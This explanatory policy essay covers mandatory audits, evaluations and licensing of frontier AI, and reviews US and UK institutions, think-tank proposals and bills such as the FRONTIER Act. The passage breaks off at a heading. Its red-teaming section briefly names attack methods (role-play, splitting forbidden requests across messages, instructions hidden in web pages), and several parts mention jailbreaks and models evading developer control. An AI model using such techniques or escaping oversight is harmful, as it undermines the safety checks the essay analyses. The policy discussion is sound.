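# Mandatory Audits and Evaluations of Generative AI: Accountability and the Risk of Restricting Deployment

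## What audits and evaluations are, and where the law can require them

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, code or actions, using models trained on large amounts of data. Developers test their systems before release, and government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States also test some of them by agreement with the companies. People disagree about whether the law should require developers to submit systems to outside examination, and whether the result should decide if a system can be released to the public. Some want a regulator or a licensed assessor to approve each system before release. Others want regular independent audits whose findings the company must respond to, but which could not block a launch. A third group opposes any general mandate because it expects mandates to hold back useful products.

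A legally required audit could be two weeks of tests on a chatbot or a long inspection of the company behind it. The two would differ in cost and in the dangers they could find.

### Evaluations, audits and licences

Suppose that a company is about to release a chatbot that answers questions about health and law, searches the web and writes code.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. For example, testers might ask a model 400 questions about growing dangerous bacteria, with its refusals turned off, and compare its answers with those of trained biologists. They would then write a report giving the score, the number of attempts and the settings. Developers often publish a summary in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

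In red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour by any means they can think of, rather than working from a fixed list of questions. They might use role-play, split a forbidden request over twenty innocent messages, or hide an instruction in a web page that the chatbot will read. They produce a log of the attacks that worked, with the exact wording of each and a judgement of how serious it is. An empty log is hard to interpret, since the chatbot may be robust or the testers may have been few and hurried.

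An audit checks a system or a company against a stated standard or claim and reports the result. Our company may promise in its safety framework, a published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, not to release a model until the biology tests are complete and a named executive has signed. The auditor would ask for the test logs, check that the tested version is the one about to be released, interview the people who ran the tests and look for the signature. The auditor would then report whether the evidence supports the company's claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this checking of claims "verification", and it uses "evaluation" more broadly than most, for measuring organisations as well as models. The paper is the fullest proposal for audits of the leading AI companies. It is also a work of advocacy, and some of its 48 contributors work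 at bodies that already test models professionally, such as METR and Apollo Research.

An auditor needs something to audit against, and a company can get a clean report by meeting a weak commitment. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, distinguish two kinds of rule that people often confuse: AI standards, which set out what a system must do or what its vendor must do with it, and audit standards, which set out how an auditor must work. A country could have excellent audit standards and almost no AI standards.

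Certification and licensing are decisions based on such evidence. A certifier compares the chatbot, or the company, with a published standard and issues a certificate that states what it covers and when it expires. The company can usually sell the chatbot without a certificate, unless a customer or a statute requires one. A licence is the state's permission to release the chatbot. Releasing it without a licence is unlawful, and the state can attach conditions to the licence or revoke it.

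### From algorithm audits to government testing

Auditors examined computer systems long before generative AI, and Manheim and colleagues trace formal standards for this work back to at least the 1990s. The first AI audits to attract much public debate examined algorithms that make or inform decisions about people, such as those used in hiring or lending, mostly for bias and accountability. Developers also began reporting on their own models through "model cards", which researchers proposed in 2019 as a standard description of a model and its performance. The red-teaming of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was part of newer safety work that tested whether a general-purpose model could help someone do serious damage.

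Governments became involved in November 2023, when Britain set up the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described it as the first state-backed organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI. The United States founded its own institute, and in April 2024 the two countries agreed to test advanced models jointly, according to the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The US institute made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In June 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would turn the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

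CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its new name, adopted recently, is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It works through voluntary agreements and focuses on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It is small: ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and reported in November that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

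The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and tests leading systems before and after release. Like its American counterpart, it cannot require companies to take part. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models. Shortly before, in September 2026, the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

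### Four choices in any mandate

A legislature that wants to make voluntary audits or evaluations mandatory has to decide who conducts them, what they examine, when they take place, and what happens after a bad result. These decisions are largely separate, so two laws can both require "independent testing" and have little else in common.

The examiner can be the developer, a firm the developer hires, a private body the government licenses (often called an independent verification organization) or the government itself. Developers know their systems best but also have the most to gain from a favourable result. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on in-house safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Outsiders have less of a conflict of interest, but they often lack the access they need to judge a system. An examiner's access therefore matters about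 as much as its identity. CAISI's testers frequently receive models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets them measure a model's capabilities separately from the effectiveness of its filters. A tester with only the public chatbot can only measure the two together.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by this kind of depth on a scale of four "assurance levels". At level one, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level four, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one, recommend that the companies nearest the frontier reach level two soon, and concede that levels three and four are not yet feasible. If they are right, no auditor could now satisfy a law that required certainty that a company was not lying.

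An audit or evaluation can examine the model, the finished product or the whole company. For the imagined chatbot, the model is the trained network, and the product adds the filters, standing instructions, web search and code tools. Tests of one may reveal little about the other. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, an early 2023 program that used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Developers had assumed that a model that only produced text could not do this, so no internal audit had checked for it. Someone may also steal the model before it goes on sale, or tamper with the training data in ways that leave no visible trace in the finished network. An examiner who has only the chatbot will find neither problem, which is a reason to examine the company as well.

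A law can require an audit or evaluation before internal deployment, before release, at fixed intervals, or after an incident. Each option leaves a gap. In internal deployment, the company's engineers may use a new model for their own work months before customers see it, so a check just before release comes too late for anything that goes wrong in those months. An annual audit could have described a version of ChatGPT that no longer existed, because in less than a year the product moved from one underlying model to a second, then gained image input and image generation. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance with new reviews at each major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring in between. Findings would lapse once their assumptions stopped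 holding.

The three camps disagree most about what should happen after a bad result. The mildest consequence is publication, which leaves customers, insurers and courts to react. A stronger law requires the developer to correct the fault by a deadline. The strongest blocks the release or forces the product's withdrawal. Developers have fixed faults that British and American testers found before release, though no law required them to. But the developer currently decides whether to fix a fault, and the Commons committee lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the UK's framework. The choice of remedy also depends on timing, because some products can't be corrected after release. Our company could patch its chatbot the week after a bad report, but if it had released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, it could not patch the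 copies already on other people's machines.

### Compute thresholds

A mandate must also specify who it applies to, since few people want the same duties for a student's project and a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties apply. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

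A developer can estimate training computation before training begins, so nobody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. But computation is only a proxy for danger. Manheim and colleagues point out that greater size often brings greater ability but does not determine it, as the arrival of "reasoning" models showed. Brundage and colleagues instead define the frontier by performance, as anything no more than a year behind the best systems on a broad set of benchmarks. Performance is closer to what people fear, though a company could not be sure whether its model met this definition until the model had been built and measured.

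### Misses and false alarms

Any test used to decide which systems can be deployed will sometimes clear a dangerous system (a miss) and sometimes hold back a safe one (a false alarm).

A hypothetical example shows how the two are related. Suppose 100 systems come up for release and 10 are dangerous. A test scores each from 0 to 100 on how much it would help an amateur build a weapon. Safe systems average 30 and dangerous ones 60, but the test is noisy, so each group's scores form a bell curve around its average with a standard deviation of 15 points. The regulator blocks every system that scores above a chosen threshold.

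| Test and rule | Safe systems held back (of 90) | Dangerous systems cleared (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, block above 50 | about 8 | about 2.5 |
| Original test, block above 40 | about 23 | about 0.9 |
| Sharper test (deviation of 7.5), block above 45 | about 2 | about 0.2 |

Lowering the mark from 50 to 40 stops more dangerous systems, but it also stops about nine additional safe ones for each additional dangerous one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm in question. Delaying nine chatbots does little harm compared with releasing a model that would help someone start an epidemic, but a lot compared with releasing one that gives poor tax advice. Only the sharper test reduces both errors, and it requires better access, better questions or more skilled testers, which a legislature does not get merely by moving the mark. A real regulator would be worse off than this imaginary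 one because it would not know how many of the 100 systems were dangerous and would have to guess the shape of both curves.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the law requires after a bad result. If it requires only publication, a mistaken result brings the developer some bad press and the work of rebutting it. Where a product needs approval before release, the same mistake keeps it from everyone who would have used it until somebody corrects the finding.

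## The case for approval before release

Requiring approval before release will delay some safe products. Supporters think the delay is worthwhile for a small class of models that could help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid, or that could escape their developers' control. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the centre-left Washington think tank Third Way, proposes a mandatory review of every frontier model and a legal ban on releasing any that fail.

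### The argument

A developer earns the revenue from a new model, but if someone used the model to start an epidemic, most of the people who died would not be the developer's customers. They could not have protected themselves by choosing another product. Their families may not recover much by suing either, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $5 million. A $20 million test that removed the danger would then cost shareholders more than it saved them, even though it would prevent $100 million of expected damage.

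Competition makes the problem worse. If one company spends two extra months on testing and its rival does not, the rival signs up the customers. Both might prefer that everyone test for two months, but neither can make that happen alone. A legal requirement would impose the same wait on both. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether companies are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The argument weakens if a rival can escape the rule. Sexton would cover any developer that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, including foreign companies that sell there. The rule would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that posts its model's weights online.

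Some harms also cannot be undone. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, or make someone forget how to grow a pathogen. Holding back a safe model for six weeks deprives its users of six weeks of benefit, but a regulator that clears a dangerous open-weight model cannot reverse the decision. This matters less for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because access can be shut off. Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 ended worldwide when the US government used export controls to suspend it in June 2026, though a shutdown does not undo what users have already done with a model.

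Companies already submit models to CAISI voluntarily, but Sexton argues that a law would still matter because they can stop at any time. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition complains that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A law that only requires disclosure leaves a different gap, because a company could publish everything it had to and still release a model that its own safety staff thought dangerous.

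Supporters of approval before release conclude that the burden of proof should shift to companies. Companies can ordinarily sell a product until someone shows that it is dangerous. Under an approval rule, they could not sell it until someone had accepted evidence that it was safe enough. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but when a test is inconclusive, a company could release the model only under the ordinary rule.

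### Medicines, aircraft and cars

Sexton also appeals to precedent, saying that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. This is true of medicines and reactors, but American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the government checks some of them and can order recalls afterwards. This system is closer to what opponents of a release veto want.

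A more serious problem with the comparison to medicines is that nobody has agreed on one measure of whether a general-purpose chatbot works. A company testing a blood-pressure drug says in advance what will count as success, such as a fall in pressure after twelve weeks compared with a placebo. The regulator can then weigh a measured benefit against measured side effects. A chatbot writes code, explains contracts and keeps lonely people company, and a regulator would have little evidence for weighing all its benefits against all its risks.

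One reply is that regulators can require approval without judging whether a model is useful. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, names cars, aircraft and drugs as the best analogies but proposes regulation based on the Federal Aviation Administration's approach. The FAA certifies that an aircraft design is safe and leaves airlines to decide whether it is worth buying. Amodei would have outsiders test AI models for only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

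I think this reply answers half of the objection, because a safety licence does not need an agreed measure of success. But it does need an agreed measure of danger, and none exists yet for some of these risks. For example, there is no agreement on how much help with a pathogen is too much, or for whom. Sexton concedes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". Supporters can answer that a demanding rule would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, since they would need the results to sell anything. That may well happen, but the first regulators would have to choose a cut-off before the better tests existed.

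If the licence were narrowed to catastrophic dangers, the review would not address harms such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's delusions or giving bad medical advice, and those would need a different law.

### Third Way's design

Sexton lists eight attributes of a good vetting regime. It should be mandatory for frontier models, defined by both training volume and capability. It should be comprehensive, with an independent evaluation before launch to determine whether the model is safe to release. Oversight should be continuous, from development until well after release. Access should be tiered, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting a model first. Decisions to block or clear a model should be flexible, which means they expire after a time and can be reversed where possible. Evaluations should be as transparent as practicable. The rules should be pro-competitive, so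 that compliance does not deter responsible newcomers. Reviewers should also draw on both classified and unclassified information, which means consulting the intelligence agencies.

Tiered access seems to me the most useful item because it reduces the harm from false alarms. A power company could use a new model to find vulnerabilities in its own software while the public waited. But if a refusal rests on classified evidence, the public cannot check it, and the developer may not be able to either. That could bring back some of the unexplained decisions Sexton wants to get away from.

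The memo leaves open who should decide. CAISI is the simpler choice because its powers would be clear and it could handle classified information more easily. But government agencies usually move slowly, while the industry releases models every few months, and choosing CAISI would concentrate authority in the executive branch. The alternative is to license independent verification organizations, the private examiners described earlier. They might work faster and be harder for politicians to pressure, but the developers would pay them, and Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps.

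Capacity matters under either arrangement. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year; the Associated Press later put the budget at $10 million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says a release gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It also suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If Congress required approval but did not pay for enough testers, the regulator would have to either keep models waiting or clear them after a rushed review.

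### What Anthropic's proposals would block

Amodei's essay, the best-known call for such a power from inside the industry, says that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The detailed proposal is milder than the essay and does not require anyone to approve each model before launch.

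Anthropic (2026) published that proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, together with the essay. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their own models for the four dangers, publish a system card with each major release and publish a wider risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to begin regularly engaging an outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the most capable models, question the company and publish a review.

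The framework then offers legislators a menu of ways to "block or deter" unsafe models. In the main option, a government agency looks for four violations:

- the company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the company's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with safeguards on.

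The agency could seek fines, or a ban on deploying further covered models until the company corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. Under one optional safeguard, it could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

A company with a clean record could therefore release a new model without prior approval. Since the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", a model could easily be found dangerous only after its public release, unless the company had already been using it internally. The ban would then apply to the next model. The threat of a ban gives developers a strong reason to take evaluations seriously, but it leaves the burden of proof largely where it is now.

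Anthropic's later draft bill sets narrower conditions for blocking a release. Politico obtained the confidential text in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the release.

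AI agents hacked or probed several websites in the summer of 2026. Politico reported that none of those incidents appeared to have caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The test is foreseeable risk, so actual damage would not settle a case, but I doubt a judge would have stopped many of those models under this wording.

### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. The Energy Department would set up an evaluation programme within 90 days of the law's passage, and every developer of a covered system would have to take part. Developers would have to hand over materials such as code, training data, model weights and details of architecture and training on request. Nobody could deploy a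 covered system without meeting these duties, and each day of violation would cost at least $1 million. A 90-day violation would cost at least $90 million, which the largest developers could pay but which could ruin a small one.

The department would test for dangers such as loss of control and, within 360 days of the law's passage, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill would stop a developer that refuses to cooperate with testing, but not one that cooperates and gets an alarming result. It therefore requires evaluation rather than approval, though Congress could use what it learned to write an approval law later. The two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, and Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes their letter: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

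Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the argument for approval. Schiff had called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), and he introduced the bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the bill would set up a full licensing regime for advanced models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Independent verification organizations would evaluate the models, and a developer could not release one without approval. An inconclusive test would presumably leave the model unreleased. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

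The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, relies on government testers. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three recent bills that they compare, and Maloy's support makes it the only one of those three with a Republican sponsor. Under the draft:

1. The government places its own evaluators inside AI companies.
2. They test a model before the company uses it internally, and before it goes to outside customers.
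3. The model has to meet safety standards that the government sets.
4. The Commerce Secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous.

The second step covers the months of internal use that an ordinary release gate misses. Beyond testing, the draft would let CAISI make companies set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which directly addresses harm to outsiders, at least up to what a company can pay.

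Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, the main duties would begin in mid-2028, after developers had released several more generations of models. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes that power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". But until the main duties began, the government could halt models without most of the testing that is supposed to inform its decision.

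Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate safety bill in the autumn, according to a Politico report relayed by Bot Mutiny. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups resisted because they wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. The ARI coalition's letter to the Senate on 16 September asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and more internal and external examination of models before deployment, but it did not explicitly ask for a licence.

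### Political use of the power to refuse

A government that can refuse a release for safety reasons can also refuse one because it dislikes the company. It might delay a critic's product, speed up an ally's, or demand changes to what a chatbot says about the president. A developer would find an improper motive hard to prove, because judgements about rare dangers leave much room for discretion.

Sexton takes the danger seriously and cites the Fable 5 suspension as an example. The order followed a call from another company about a jailbreak, a way around the model's guardrails, rather than a systematic evaluation. Sexton says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no such order. Sexton concludes that officials already have a veto in practice and use it as they see fit, so a statute with published criteria would constrain them.

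That is a good argument for a statute, but only for one that also prevents the government from using export controls to stop a model, as it did with Fable 5. If Congress created a release licence and left those controls alone, a president who wanted to punish a company would have two ways to do it. Anthropic's October draft is the only one of these proposals I know of that addresses this directly. According to Politico, it would prohibit any other "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

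Anthropic's framework suggests other protections. The agency could be required to seek any remedy in court, or allowed to impose a provisional one that lapses unless a court upholds it. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions through fast judicial review. Private examiners would also add some distance from politicians, but less if a political appointee still makes the final decision. Sexton makes this criticism of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill built around regular audits, under which the Commerce Secretary issues the emergency orders.

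These protections work best for a power to block, where the government has to justify stopping a model. They work less well for a true approval rule, because an official who wants to hurt a company can delay the decision without ever issuing an order. A deadline would help, but legislators would have to decide what happens when it passes. If models are then released automatically, an understaffed regulator will miss dangerous ones. If they stay blocked, officials can still hurt a company by delaying. A fast appeal to a court with technical advisers might be the least bad answer, and supporters of approval would do well to include one in their bills.

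## The case for regular independent audits without a veto on release

Supporters of regular audits want an outside examiner to inspect each leading developer at fixed intervals and report to the government. The developer would still decide when to release its models, because supporters don't want the government to be able to delay a release by failing to act. The government could step in only in an emergency.

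Suppose that five developers each release six models a year, and that a safety review takes a team of testers four weeks. A rule requiring approval before each release would mean 30 reviews a year. Three teams could manage that on average, but if all five developers finished a model in the same month, two of them would wait an extra four weeks. If each developer instead had two audits a year, the teams would have ten longer examinations to do, on dates they knew in advance. If the teams fell behind, their reports would be late, but developers could still release their models.

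An audit of the whole company can also cover internal deployment. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment praised the FRONTIER Act, the main American bill of this kind, for offering "actual insight into labs-as-entities and their internal deployments". His remark appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable reactions from the office of Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

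### What an auditor would do

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a leading developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The standards include the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice, so a company could not pass merely by promising little.

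The paper proposes that audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the system; theft of models or user data; and social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. This list is broader than those in the bills in Congress, and it would cover a chatbot that reinforced a teenager's delusions.

Auditors would need access to the company's staff, its governance records, the inside of the model, the training process, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. Companies worry that this would expose their secrets. The paper suggests letting only some of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share, although the auditor would then have to trust the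 summary.

How much access an auditor needs depends on which of the paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit has to reach. Suppose a developer claims its new model gives amateurs no serious help with biological weapons. The examples below illustrate how an auditor might check that claim at each level.

- **AAL-1** relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor might run its own biology questions on the model and read the company's test results, but accept the company's word that customers will get the same version.
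- **AAL-2** brings more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. The auditor might read the raw test logs, interview the testers separately and ask whether engineers are already using a more capable model that nobody has tested.
- **AAL-3** takes still less for granted and extends to the full range of relevant systems and processes. The auditor might compare records of computer use with the list of declared training runs, to see whether any large run is missing.
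- **AAL-4** requires the auditor to rule out serious deception, such as forged logs or a second model that the company had hidden.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer, and early trials of the two higher levels by the most advanced ones. Those higher levels are not yet feasible, so audits required by a law passed now would catch carelessness and broken promises more reliably than fraud.

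None of the paper's eight recommendations gives an auditor a veto. Insurers would put pressure on the companies, and so would government departments that made audits a condition of buying AI. An oversight body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The paper also recommends rules on conflicts of interest, since the companies would usually pay for their own audits.

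### Regulatory markets

The proposal to license private examiners goes back to an idea called "regulatory markets". Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, traces that idea to an April 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government would set objectives and license private regulators, who would compete to find the best way of meeting them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed.

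This would let a government use expertise that it cannot easily hire. King expects former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and staff from the government safety institutes to set up such firms. Rules could also change faster, because a private regulator can rewrite its tests without waiting for a new statute.

The scheme works best when the government can measure the outcome it wants. If it licensed private regulators for self-driving cars, it could count the crashes per million miles and drop the regulators with bad records. It can't do this for epidemics started with the help of AI, because a good regulator and a bad one would probably both record none in a given year, and even one would be too many. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires some of the technical expertise it wanted the regulators to provide.

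Competition also rewards examiners for things other than rigour. King argues that no developer wants an examiner that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer might also prefer a lenient examiner. In King's account, the threat of losing their licence for biased or shoddy work keeps examiners strict.

### Audit clauses in the states

California came close to requiring yearly audits in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The bill also went beyond audits by prohibiting the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

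Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His veto message objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system would be used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to even basic functions. These objections concern which systems the bill covered and how heavily it regulated them, so a narrower bill could have kept the audits.

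California's next law, SB 53, left out the audit requirement. The law, which Newsom signed a year later, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

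In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed S.B. 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to the government-relations firm ML Strategies, it is the first state measure to require annual independent third-party audits of frontier models. In July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office listed the Illinois act with the California and New York laws among the state "frontier-safety statutes" that the FRONTIER Act was meant to displace.

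### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan began with a much larger plan, a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that ran to nearly 300 pages and was released on 4 June 2026. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, with the override then expiring unless Congress renewed it. King notes that the draft also gave CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, a role in the private verification system and authorised $100 million a year for it.

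More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "net-negative as written".

Seven weeks later the two offices introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing and employs Brundage, also welcomed it but wanted some auditing provisions clarified.

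The bill applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and divides these developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. The basic tier has no financial test. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier. King points out that a company with huge spending but no sales would fall outside that tier.

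The table covers one year for three imaginary developers, with the bill fully in effect. Each releases two new models and discovers that a hacker has copied the weights of one of them.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | What it has to do in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab (basic tier) | $20 million and $600 million | Publish a transparency report with each model; report the theft to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
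| Start-up ("large") | $400 million and $3 billion | All of the above; review its safety framework; have one compliance audit and publish a redacted copy; normally send four summaries of the risks from internal use; renew its registration and pay a fee |
| Established company ("very large") | $60 billion and $90 billion | All of the above; retain a licensed verification organization, which reports on it at least twice |

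None of the three needs permission to release either model. The transparency report, which includes the results of the developer's own risk assessments, can come out on the day of release.

The start-up's compliance audit checks whether it has followed its own safety framework. The auditor must have relevant expertise but does not need a licence, and neither party may have a financial stake in the other. The start-up can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. It must give the auditor access to the records, systems and staff interviews the audit requires. It can insist that the auditor read sensitive papers on its premises and take no copies.

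The established company has this audit too, but its independent verification organization (IVO) has the harder job of judging whether the framework, and the company's practices in general, are good enough. King compares the compliance audit to a professor checking that a student has answered the question, and the IVO's assessment to judging whether the student's argument is sound.

Suppose the IVO submits a report on 1 March to the company and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would license IVOs. Both receive it at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate the text before the government sees it. By 15 March the company must tell the IVO what it has done, or will do, about any recommended corrections. The IVO then has a week to give its opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the company must send the government its response and the IVO's opinion,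 and publish a redacted version of the original report.

If a model released in May turns out to have a new and dangerous ability, the IVO has seven days to report that its earlier finding no longer holds, rather than waiting until September. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time. These provisions address much of the worry that an audit of a fast-changing product will be out of date when it appears.

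### What counts as good enough

The bill contains no technical safety standards. Each IVO applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. The common standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, by one of a few means, such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control.

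This requires someone to weigh the benefits of a general-purpose chatbot against a rare disaster, which is also a difficulty with approval before release. The definition could also be very permissive. If a model brought its users $10 billion of benefits, those benefits would equal, in a simple expected-value calculation, the expected damage from a one in 100 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Few people would accept a drug or an aircraft on those terms. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, but a developer might challenge them in court for going beyond the statute.

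An IVO would have some reason to be strict anyway. It loses its licence if the models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. An unnecessary warning would cause the developer some work and embarrassment but would not keep its product off the market, so an IVO can report doubts that an auditor with a veto might hesitate to raise. However, the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct.

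### Emergency orders

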